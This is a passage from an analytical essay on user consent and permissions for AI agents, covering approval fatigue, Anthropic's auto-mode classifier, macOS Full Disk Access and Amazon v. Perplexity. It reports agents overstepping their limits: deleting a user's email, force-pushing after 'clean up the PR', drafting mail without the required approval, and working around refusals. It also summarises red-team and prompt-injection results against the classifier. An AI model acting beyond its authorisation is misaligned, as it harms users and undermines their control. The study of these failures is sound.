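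Folder trust does worst on specific scope. The user approves a location, but what that approval permits depends on whatever the folder contains at the time, including anything added since she decided. Folder trust can also weaken later safeguards. A project may include a list of actions that the agent can take without asking, and Anthropic says Claude Code applies this list once the user trusts the folder. Trusting the folder therefore lets the folder's authors decide which future permission requests she won't see.

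Some tools also treat other actions as granting trust. Snowflake says that CoCo Desktop automatically trusts a workspace when the user adds it to the Agent Manager. Visual Studio Code automatically trusts certain managed environments, such as GitHub's hosted workspaces. Google explains that when Gemini CLI is connected to a code editor, it gives the editor's trust setting priority over its own records, so a decision the user made about one program also applies to another. In O'Neill's terms, these users consented to adding a workspace or using an editor's features, but that does not mean they consented to the further permission unless they saw the connection.

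All of these tools let the user revoke trust, with varying effort. Gemini CLI has a command that reopens the original dialog for the current folder. Zed's command clears all trust decisions at once, which is heavy-handed, but it also restarts the editor to stop anything started under the old permission. Anthropic states that if a user starts Claude Code in her home directory, which typically contains most of her files, her trust expires automatically after one session and no setting can make it permanent.

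A grant can also lapse when what it covers changes. Visual Studio, Microsoft's older and larger development program, began doing this for MCP servers in 2026. According to Microsoft (2026), the program compares a server's configuration with the version the user last trusted before it starts the server. Once the server is running, the program also checks whether the tools and instructions it offers have changed. If it finds any changes, the user has to review them before the server may continue. This ties her permission to something she had the chance to inspect, which a list of folder paths cannot do. It also means she has to review a server every week if its makers change it that often.

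## Approval prompts in coding agents and the classifiers replacing them

A coding agent normally still faces restrictions after the user trusts a folder. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the usual starting mode until August 2026, the user must approve most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network before the agent takes them. This comes close to the separate grants that the renaming example supports, since the user decides about one action at a time and can see what the agent proposes. But a user can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions in a working day. Many users develop *approval fatigue* and approve requests without examining them, and others look for a way to stop the requests altogether.

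### How users stop the prompts

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a user can reduce the prompts in several ways. The mildest lets the agent edit files in the project freely but still requires it to ask before running most commands. A user can also write an allow-rule, a standing instruction to run commands of a certain form without asking. A rule for one test command gives the agent little extra power, but a rule for any command beginning with "python" lets it do nearly anything, including deleting files or sending them to a stranger, because Python is a general programming language.

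Claude Code's broadest option is to bypass permissions. Anthropic recommends this only inside an isolated container or virtual machine. The first time a user chooses it, Claude Code shows her a dialog for accepting responsibility for actions taken without permission checks. It saves her answer and doesn't show the dialog again.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives figures for how common these choices had become by the summer.

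| Behaviour in Claude Code | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Permission prompts that users reject | 3% |
| Plans that users reject | 39% |
| Active command-line users who have written a shell allow-rule by hand | 49.5% |
| Users who have bypassed permissions or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permissions bypassed | 25% |

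An approval rate of 97% is consistent with careful reading, because most commands are routine. If 98 in 100 were harmless, a user who examined every one would approve 98% of them. Users' responses to plans are more informative. Claude Code can write a plan before it changes anything, and users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the rate for single actions. A plan is written in ordinary language, which makes it easier to object to than a line of shell code. But many of these rejections may be requests for revisions, since the option reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user explain what to change.

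The allow-rules are stronger evidence. About 5% of users allow every shell command, and another 43% have rules allowing general-purpose programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. If both figures are shares of all active users, as they appear to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule by hand removed the check on nearly every action. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Few of these users can have meant to authorise everything. Someone who allows "python" because she is tired of approving a test script also allows any other Python program the agent writes.

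The 25% figure is harder to interpret because Anthropic does not report how many of those sessions ran in containers, where bypassing the prompts can be sensible.

### What goes wrong, and what users say they do

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dated February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the set excludes cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output.

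Problems with user review of the agents' actions contributed to 105 of these reports. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). The 80 cases aren't enough to estimate the risk of automatic approval, because nobody knows how many people use it without incident, and people are more likely to post about serious failures than about uneventful use. Failures in the agents' own safeguards were a more common factor, contributing to 218 reports.

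The uninformative prompts matter more for consent. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. OpenAI's coding agent Codex showed a user a dense one-line script for replacing a single word in a file, and offered never to ask again about the editing command the script used. A user who reads such prompts with full attention still lacks the facts she needs, so they fail the test of disclosure even when she isn't fatigued.

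For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests."

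Respondents reasonably save their closest attention for certain requests. About three-quarters say they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and nearly two-thirds say the same of unexpected requests. This works only if dangerous requests look dangerous, and the setup script shows that they may not. The respondents were also volunteers recruited through professional contacts and online communities, and people tend to overstate how careful they are.

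The researchers conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because it may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline. This applies whether the tool is offering a standing rule such as "don't ask again" or predicting the user's next answer. Asking people to set rules in advance may not help much either. The researchers cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", which only postponed the decision, and they then approved most of the overreach when prompted.

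### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic commissioned a study to measure directly how well people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in the vendor's test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved.

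Anthropic also gave the same 1,053 commands to its *permission classifier*, a model that decides for the user whether an agent's action may proceed. The testers refused 143 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
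|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A tired human reviewer adds little protection to an automatic check. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to spot.

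The testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, about 17% of those that appeared early but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with habituation, but Anthropic does not report whether the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random. If the vendor didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest.

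The main reason to doubt the study is its setting, because the testers had no work of their own at risk and could reasonably have assumed that a vendor's test environment was disposable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and several interviewees said they pay less attention there. The 13.6% figure therefore probably understates what the same people would catch on their own machines, although nobody has measured the difference.

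Other features of the study favoured the testers. They knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real agent's overreach often looks like a sensible next step. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own projects, they would still approve well over half. The study is good evidence that ordinary clicking through approval prompts is a poor safeguard, but it can't show how the classifier compares with an engineer carefully reviewing changes to a system she is responsible for.

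### How the classifier works

Anthropic released auto mode, the setting that uses this classifier, as a research preview in March 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). Most actions in auto mode never reach the classifier. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without a check, on the reasoning that the user can review and reverse edits later. The user's narrow allow-rules still apply, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as a rule allowing any Python command, until the user leaves the mode. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

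According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages that the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could argue persuasively for a bad action, and the file and web contents because they could carry a prompt injection. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

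The classifier also receives the project's CLAUDE.md file, which holds written instructions for the agent. In a downloaded project, a stranger may have written that file. Anthropic refuses to take the classifier's settings from a project's folder for this reason, so it is a little surprising that it still gives the classifier CLAUDE.md.

The review has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage reasons about the same material before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help went beyond what the user had authorised.

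| | Benign actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode bearable to use by reducing the share of harmless actions the classifier wrongly stops from about one in twelve to about one in 250. But it also raises the share of overeager actions the classifier misses from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 examples, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The examples also came from Anthropic's own staff, and the company has changed the classifier many times since March.

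When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and tries to find a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

### Mistaking a request for consent

To decide whether to allow an action, the classifier must determine what the user has authorised. Anthropic's rules treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and they don't count a question such as "can we fix this?" as an instruction. A force-push, for example, overwrites the shared copy of a project's history and can destroy other people's work. In its guide to configuring auto mode, Anthropic explains that asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises one, but asking it to "clean up the repo" does not.

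Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that the classifier had let through. In most cases, the classifier had correctly identified the action as a force-push or a deletion but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push. In others, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier took that single approval to cover the new one.

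O'Neill's account of consent describes this error. The user agreed to an action under one description, "clean up the PR", and the classifier approved a particular means of doing it as if she had agreed to that too. As at Alder Hey, the mistake was easier to make because there was real consent to something.

Reading every request strictly would create its own problem, because people who delegate a task expect to leave some of the means to whoever does it. A user who had to name every step would gain little by delegating. Anthropic tested a version of the classifier that ignored the user's messages and judged only the actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic also tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

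A reasonable compromise is to require more specific consent as the potential damage becomes larger and harder to undo, and Anthropic's rules now roughly follow this approach. Ordinary edits need no further permission. A destructive command needs a message that directly and specifically describes it. No message can authorize sending confidential data outside, so the user must leave auto mode or run the command herself.

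Misreading a refusal is just as serious. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* rejected several requests from Codex, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. Someone who says no may be objecting to one command or to the whole approach, and a yes-or-no prompt doesn't record which. In auto mode, a user can state a limit in her own words, such as "don't push", and the classifier will block matching actions. But Claude Code shortens long conversations, and the limit is lost if the message that stated it is removed, so only a formal rule in the settings is sure to last.

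Auto mode can also leave the classifier with less information, because it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. Those questions give the user a chance to say exactly what she wants, so when the agent asks fewer of them, the classifier has to infer more from her first instruction.

### Anthropic's safety case and Willison's reservations

Anthropic argues that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts, and it has evidence beyond the experiment. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and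 2.4% of those in auto mode.

That comparison is suggestive but not very strong evidence. Users choose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions only, so if the safety systems flag auto-mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, the auto-mode percentage will fall without any improvement in safety.

Outside testers also attacked the classifier. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against Codex, which has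 its own automatic reviewer, but OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

The classifier may have contributed little to the strong result against prompt injection. With permissions bypassed and no classifier, an average of only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, because the models had learned to resist them.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) fully accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he had three reservations. The classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He thought Anthropic's large claims about prompt injection needed more independent confirmation. He also found it hard to see how any classifier could recognise a malicious package when installing it looks like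 a normal step in running a project's tests. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked about 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. A perfect score against a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a system can withstand an attacker who studies it and adapts. Willison concluded that anyone whose agent might attract an attacker should run it in a sandbox. Anthropic does not claim that auto mode removes the risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

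### From many small grants to one default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team subscriptions, as Hall reported in *PSA* (2026). Users who had never chosen a mode saw a one-time notice with a link to the manual. Users who had set a different default might be asked once whether to switch, and kept their setting if they declined.

Whether this was an improvement depends on what the user was doing before. A quarter of sessions had started with permissions bypassed, and many users had a rule allowing any Python command. In those cases, auto mode checks actions that previously ran without review, so the agents have less power than before. For users who approved prompts by reflex, it replaces a safeguard that barely worked with one that works better.

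Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for users who really did read each request, because it replaces their judgement with a classifier that will sometimes make mistakes. These users can return to manual approval with a single key combination, and the only drawback is the interruptions they were already willing to accept. Their choice is therefore more voluntary than that of users whose editor disables its agent entirely until they trust a folder.

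The new default is stronger as a safety measure than as a form of consent. Anthropic's manual describes what the agent can do in auto mode without asking as "Everything, with background safety checks". This replaces many small permissions with one very large one, and a user who starts in auto mode by default has done nothing to grant it. O'Neill would not count the user's silence as consent, although on Miller and Wertheimer's model a clear notice and an easy way to opt out could amount to fair dealing.

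But most of the small grants were not informed either. They satisfied the program's rule that someone must press yes, which is consent only in Faden and Beauchamp's second sense. Auto mode drops that formality and instead protects the user by limiting the agent to what she appears to have asked for. This narrows the surplus authority the agent can use, without requiring her to understand or approve the limits. Her safety then depends less on her consent, which is no better informed than before.

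It also makes responsibility harder to assign. A user who bypasses permissions must first accept responsibility for the consequences in a dialog she cannot miss, but a user who starts in auto mode by default never does so. If the classifier mistakes "clean up the PR" for permission to destroy a colleague's work, and the agent acts on that mistake, it would be unfair to say that the user authorised the destruction.

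Claude Code lets users keep separate consent for the few actions where it matters most. For example, a user can write a rule that always asks before the agent pushes code to a shared server, even in auto mode. These rules match the text of a command, so the prompt may not appear if the agent writes the same command in another form. By default, Claude Code also asks separately the first time the agent uses its file tools to read something outside the project. The user can keep allowing this, block it from now on, or choose to be asked again next time. The question is specific, concerns a power that many tasks don't need, and comes when the user can see what the access is for. Either of the first two answers also applies to later sessions, so the question adds very little to approval fatigue.

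By 28 September, when Aleinikov (2026) published *Claude Code Modes Compared*, Anthropic had made auto mode the default more widely. The current edition of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists it as the built-in starting mode for interactive sessions in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code, no longer only on certain subscriptions. Manual mode remains available, and Anthropic recommends it for sensitive work and unfamiliar code. People who bypass permissions can now also turn off one of the few remaining prompts in that mode, a warning before commands that could delete critical folders.

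On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic would email Enterprise customers before the change reached them, but the email goes to administrators, not to the employees whose agents would stop asking for approval. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but the published data cover only Claude Code. Programmers can recognise a force-push in the agent's log. Many users of the other apps lack that training and may find it harder to notice when auto mode has allowed something it should have blocked.

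## Assistants that need whole accounts, disks and browsers

A coding agent can do useful work inside a single folder, but an assistant that answers email, finds an old receipt or books a trip needs much broader access, which users usually grant in one large step. A user can connect an account, typically by signing in to her mail provider and authorizing it to issue the assistant its own key through the OAuth standard. She can also give a desktop agent access to her disk, or let an agent work in a browser where she is logged in. A mail assistant is of little use without a mailbox, so a user who declines gives up nearly the whole product.

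Access to a logged-in browser gives an agent the most power on any one site. A mail provider can issue a key that allows reading but not sending. But a website generally can't distinguish an agent in the user's browser from the user, so the agent can do almost anything there that the user could, such as placing orders or deleting files.

### Five commercial agents compared

Michael and Roesner tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in late May and early June 2026, alongside the survey of research systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They set up each agent in a clean environment with an account created for the test. They gave the chatbots access to a Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a local folder. They then assigned tasks, such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated them under every available setting. Finally, they revoked the permission and checked whether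 the agent had lost access.

| Agent | Access | Choices open to the user | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | Gmail | Always allow, needs approval, or blocked | Some actions went ahead without approval under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Local folder | Allow or refuse when asked | No way to withdraw folder access inside the app |
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Gmail | Approve or refuse each action | No way to approve in advance |
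| ChatGPT, agent mode | Remote browser | None | Used Gmail without the approvals that chat mode required |
| Codex | Local folder | Ask the user, or let a model review | Model review is off by default and covers every tool in the session |

In ChatGPT's chat mode, the user had to approve every action that fell under a permission, which invites approval fatigue. In agent mode, where the model controls a browser on a remote computer, the researchers found no permissions to set, even though the user's mailbox was just as private as in chat mode.

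Claude's "Needs approval" setting failed less visibly. Claude created an email draft without asking while the setting was on, and the browser's log showed that the request was marked as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. That inference overrode the choice a user makes by selecting "Needs approval", even though the draft was harmless and the researchers had asked for an email. The only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so a user could prevent such inferences only by blocking the tool. The researchers reproduced the behaviour at least three times in June and July, and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July.

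Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, did worst at letting users revoke access. A new session started without the old session's permissions, but the old session stayed in the app's history and regained access to the folder if reopened. As far as Michael and Roesner could determine, a user could permanently withdraw that access only through the operating system, if it offered a way, or by uninstalling the app. They also found that starting a new task did not remove the old one's permission, contrary to a warning in the app, so a user who relied on the warning would think she had revoked access that was still in force.

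Codex had the most openly disclosed model reviewer. OpenAI gave it a labelled setting, left it off by default and let users turn it off again at any time. But users could not have the model review file edits while they reviewed emails themselves.

A walkthrough can show what a product allows, but not what ordinary users believe about it. These products also change quickly. Where auto mode has since become the default in Claude's apps, users can at least know that a model approves some actions for them, which the "Needs approval" label hid.

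The results fit a broader study of 18 commercial web agents, *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, which Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang presented in April 2026 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Michael and Roesner report that the study found permissions too coarse, and options for revoking them missing or deceptive. It also found that the authorisation that takes effect in the system is broader than the one a user selects while working with an agent. As in the Alder Hey case, the description people agree to is narrower than what they are taken to have allowed. For example, a user might agree to have the agent look up one message, while the connection it uses gives it access to the whole mailbox.

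### Full Disk Access on the Mac

macOS blocks apps from certain protected data until the user grants access. Apple's security guide says that users should have "full transparency, consent, and control" over what apps do with their data. The Full Disk Access setting lifts most of these protections for an app at once. In *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, the Mac developer Tsai (2026) gives his own spam filter as an example. It needs the user's mail, but the permission to read her mail also exposes her messages and browsing history. He would rather not have this extra access, since it may scare off customers, but macOS gave him no way to ask for less.

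On 2 October 2026 Apple announced that it would tighten controls on Full Disk Access. In a statement quoted by Gruber (2026) in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, Apple said that some developers were exposing everything on people's systems "without users' full knowledge and understanding", and that the risk would grow as agents became more capable. Apple also said the permission existed for backup apps. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called that nonsense, having found the permission switched on for a news reader, several utilities and a football game on his own Mac. He agreed with Apple about agents, but his list also shows how routine such a broad grant had become, even for someone who writes about Macs professionally.

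Apple named no product, but commentators linked the statement to Muse, Meta's agent. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.*, had written that Muse read and uploaded his private messages without permission. Heer (2026) reports in *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* that Meta replied that Muse needs both Full Disk Access and a separate "Messages Connector" to do this. Aten says he explicitly declined the connector and later found it enabled. The developer Jeff Johnson tried to reproduce the episode and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. Heer found Aten's account too unclear to settle the matter.

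Aten and Johnson could both be right. If Aten granted Full Disk Access but declined the connector, macOS would no longer have blocked Muse from reading his messages, and the only remaining safeguard would have been a setting in Meta's own app. He would have refused one specific kind of access while granting a broad permission that included it. As Tsai points out, users also can't check what an app did with the permission, so it is hard for them to prove or dismiss such a complaint.

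People may also misunderstand the permission because they are used to how phones work. Gruber explains that an iPhone user can agree to everything Muse asks for and it still can't read her email or encrypted messages, because Apple doesn't let other companies' apps request that access. He thinks many Mac users assume they have the same protection and click OK to every request, though he acknowledges that he has no figures for how many. His explanation is plausible, and if it is right, a user could read an accurate prompt and still underestimate the access she is granting, because she trusts Apple to have blocked the most dangerous kinds.

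Apple showed its new design for Full Disk Access on 16 November, in the second test version of macOS 27.3. *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the steps for adding an app. The default button lets the user choose particular folders. To grant full access, she must press "Bypass System Protections" and click a red OK button for each type of data the app could reach before she can turn the permission on. She must also enter her password and confirm. A red stop sign then stays beside the app in the settings.

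This is far better disclosure than a single switch. Although the red buttons look like separate grants, a user who declines one can't turn on the rest, so they only make her acknowledge each part of the bundle. The folder option does give her a choice. Apple has made a similar change to a permission for controlling the computer. In macOS 27.2, one switch let an app send email, monitor the keyboard and record the screen. Hackett (2026) reports in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* that a user of macOS 27.3 can let an automation tool control Mail but not Messages. She can grant only the part of the bundle she wants, which the programmer in the renaming example could not do.

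It is hard to know which folders to grant. A developer has no way to tell macOS which ones an app needs, and the app can't detect which ones it has been given. Apple's support page advises users who are unsure to contact the developer. Tsai also wants a read-only option, because he would share data more readily with an app that couldn't damage it. Clear instructions may be enough for a spam filter, but an agent's owner doesn't know which folders she will ask about later, so the simplest way to avoid future failures is to grant everything.

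Apple has also left earlier grants in effect, so people don't have to set up their backup software again. But anyone who gave an agent full access before the change, including the users Apple was worried about in October, will not see the better explanation. Revoking the permission can also be difficult. Tsai still hears from customers whose apps don't appear in the list after they have added them, and sometimes the only fix is to reinstall macOS.

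Heer objects on competition grounds that Apple's own assistant, Siri, doesn't face these screens and has access to an app unless the user excludes it. He doesn't think Apple is tightening the setting to protect Siri, but showing a long series of red buttons for rival assistants and none for Siri will push people towards Siri whatever the motive. The difference matters for consent because Siri's access to those apps depends only on the user not objecting.

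### Access granted and task intended

Even when a user fully understands a permission, it covers only what the software may access, which can be very different from what she wants it to do. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, wrote on X that she had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait. It began deleting messages, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

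Yue was better placed than almost anyone to understand what she was granting, and the agent used only powers she had given it. But she had not authorised the deletions and had plainly said so. Software kept her permission in force, but her limit was lost because it existed only as a sentence in the conversation. Claude Code can lose instructions in the same way when it shortens a long session.

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill measured how often agents exceed their instructions. They collected 44 documented cases, turned each into a test task, and wrote 242 variations. For each task they specified what the user asked for, what would count as finishing it, and which actions would exceed the request. In one task, the user wants help with a programming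 error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but it also posts her confidential code on the forum under her name.

The test environment deliberately left forbidden actions possible, because an agent can be able to delete a file without having permission to. Four models each ran all 286 tasks in three agent programs at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of them.

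| Runs | Share exceeding authority |
|---|---|
| All runs | 19.2% |
| Low reasoning effort | 19.3% |
| High reasoning effort | 19.1% |
| Overstepping would cause direct harm | 17.9% |
| Overstepping would cause no direct harm | 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions in the environment | 17.6% |
| Ordinary pressures only | 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing | 14.0% |
| Agent did not | 21.6% |

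The rate of overstepping ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, program and effort to 26.6% for the worst. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of completed runs, so finishing the job did not show that they had stayed within bounds. The difference between harmful and harmless overstepping could be due to chance.

The researchers built every task from a situation in which an agent had already overstepped. The paper's figure of one overstep in five tasks is therefore closer to a failure rate in situations known to cause trouble than to the rate in ordinary use. The paper goes too far when it says that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. But the study may also undercount oversteps, because it recorded only the forbidden actions specified in advance. The measurement itself looks sound, since a human reviewer who checked 100 runs agreed with the automatic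 judge on 97.

The most useful result is probably that agents in matched tasks overstepped more often under ordinary pressures than under attack. Vendors mostly justify trust prompts by the danger of prompt injection, but an agent that is trying to help can also lose a user's email, even if she trusts every message in her mailbox.

Agents that consulted the user overstepped less, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, program, effort and subject area. This may not mean that asking prevents overstepping, because agents may ask more readily in tasks where the boundary is easy to see. Asking can also protect users only if they read the question. The simulated user refused every proposal that went beyond the task, whereas Anthropic's paid testers refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands.

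Still, the reports in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents fails, suggest that agents more often ask too little than too much. The study counts 276 cases of an agent taking a consequential step without asking, and 81 of an agent asking when it should have acted. The largest category in this group, with 498 cases, is agents acting outside the task's intended scope.

An agent can overstep without changing anything the user can see. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) distinguishes taking an unrequested action, such as calling an airport, from using data the user didn't offer, such as reading bank records to help plan a trip's budget. Yue noticed the deletions at once, but she might never have noticed an agent reading the bank statements that a mailbox usually contains.

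### The people whose messages are in the mailbox

Most of the text in a mailbox comes from other people, who have not chosen the agent and usually don't know it exists. Apple acknowledged in its October statement that broad access by communication apps "can also compromise the privacy of the people users are communicating with". If only the user's consent makes the access legitimate, it is unclear how that consent can cover these other people.

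People have never needed a sender's permission to show a letter to a secretary, and mail companies have long scanned messages for spam. Someone who writes to a business should expect several people and programs to handle the message. An agent that helps the recipient answer today's mail is not very different. But the permission that allows this often gives the agent access to years of correspondence, including things friends wrote in confidence, and the agent may send parts of it to its provider. A sender who would accept an agent helping with a reply could reasonably object to this wider use.

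The calculation in the renaming example leaves these people out. Suppose a mail assistant is worth 100 to its owner but exposes her to an expected loss of 75 and her correspondents to a combined expected loss of 40. A fully informed owner who considers only herself accepts because she gains 25, but she and her correspondents together lose 15. Better disclosure to her won't change her decision unless she also gives weight to their losses.

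Asking every correspondent for consent is impractical because a mailbox may hold messages from thousands of people, some of them dead, and one refusal would make the assistant hard to use. Heer notes that people already depend on each other's settings in much the same way. By default, an iPhone's backup includes the owner's message history in a form Apple can decrypt, so someone who turns on stronger encryption is still exposed if the friend they message does not. It is fair to call Apple inconsistent for this, but that doesn't make the exposure acceptable. Since senders can't refuse or revoke access, limits on the agent have to protect them, such as letting it read only recent mail or barring it from sending old messages elsewhere.

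### Amazon v. Perplexity

A website's owner, unlike a user's correspondents, can object to an assistant's access, as Amazon did with Comet, a browser whose assistant can shop for its user. Amazon told Comet's maker, the AI company Perplexity, to stop sending the assistant into its store. It then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Perplexity replied that Amazon was trying to suppress a competitor that threatened its advertising.

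On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, sided with Amazon and barred the assistant from Amazon's systems while the case continued. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Chesney relied on *Power Ventures*, an earlier case in which a company kept accessing Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook told it to stop. On this view, a customer's permission for the agent to use her account doesn't give it Amazon's permission.

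The appeals court suspended that order and then set it aside on 4 August, without deciding whose permission counts. A company breaks the hacking law only if it accesses a computer and lacks authorisation to do so. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court based its ruling on the first requirement. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity accessed its computers at all, because the user accesses them with the help of Perplexity's tool. It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the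 lower court.

Amazon has a weaker ethical claim to be asked for consent than a user's correspondents do. Its shop is open to the public, and a customer could always send a friend to buy something for her. It also has lawyers and can block software it doesn't want. Its strongest interest is in security, because if an agent goes wrong inside a customer's account, Amazon may have to deal with the result.

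The ruling makes the user's consent more important. If the visit is hers, it becomes natural to treat whatever happens during it as hers too, including a purchase she never wanted. But a decision about access to computers doesn't settle who should pay for that purchase. She would also need to know how the tool works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's description of the assistant taking screenshots of the browser, sending them to Perplexity's servers and receiving instructions on where to go next. The screenshots may show her address and past orders on a shopping page, and they will show other people's messages if she uses the assistant on a webmail page.

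## Browser plugins, certificate warnings and experiments on repeated warnings

Browser makers asked users for broad grants of trust long before assistants such as Comet existed. From the mid-1990s, much of the web's video, animation, games and business software depended on plugins, separate programs that a browser loads to show content it can't handle itself. A visitor who declined the plugin usually saw an empty box. Over the next twenty years, browser makers changed how they asked for permission to run plugins several times, and eventually stopped asking. Researchers have also done most of their experiments on repeated warnings in browsers, and these experiments are the best evidence of how far a click shows informed consent.

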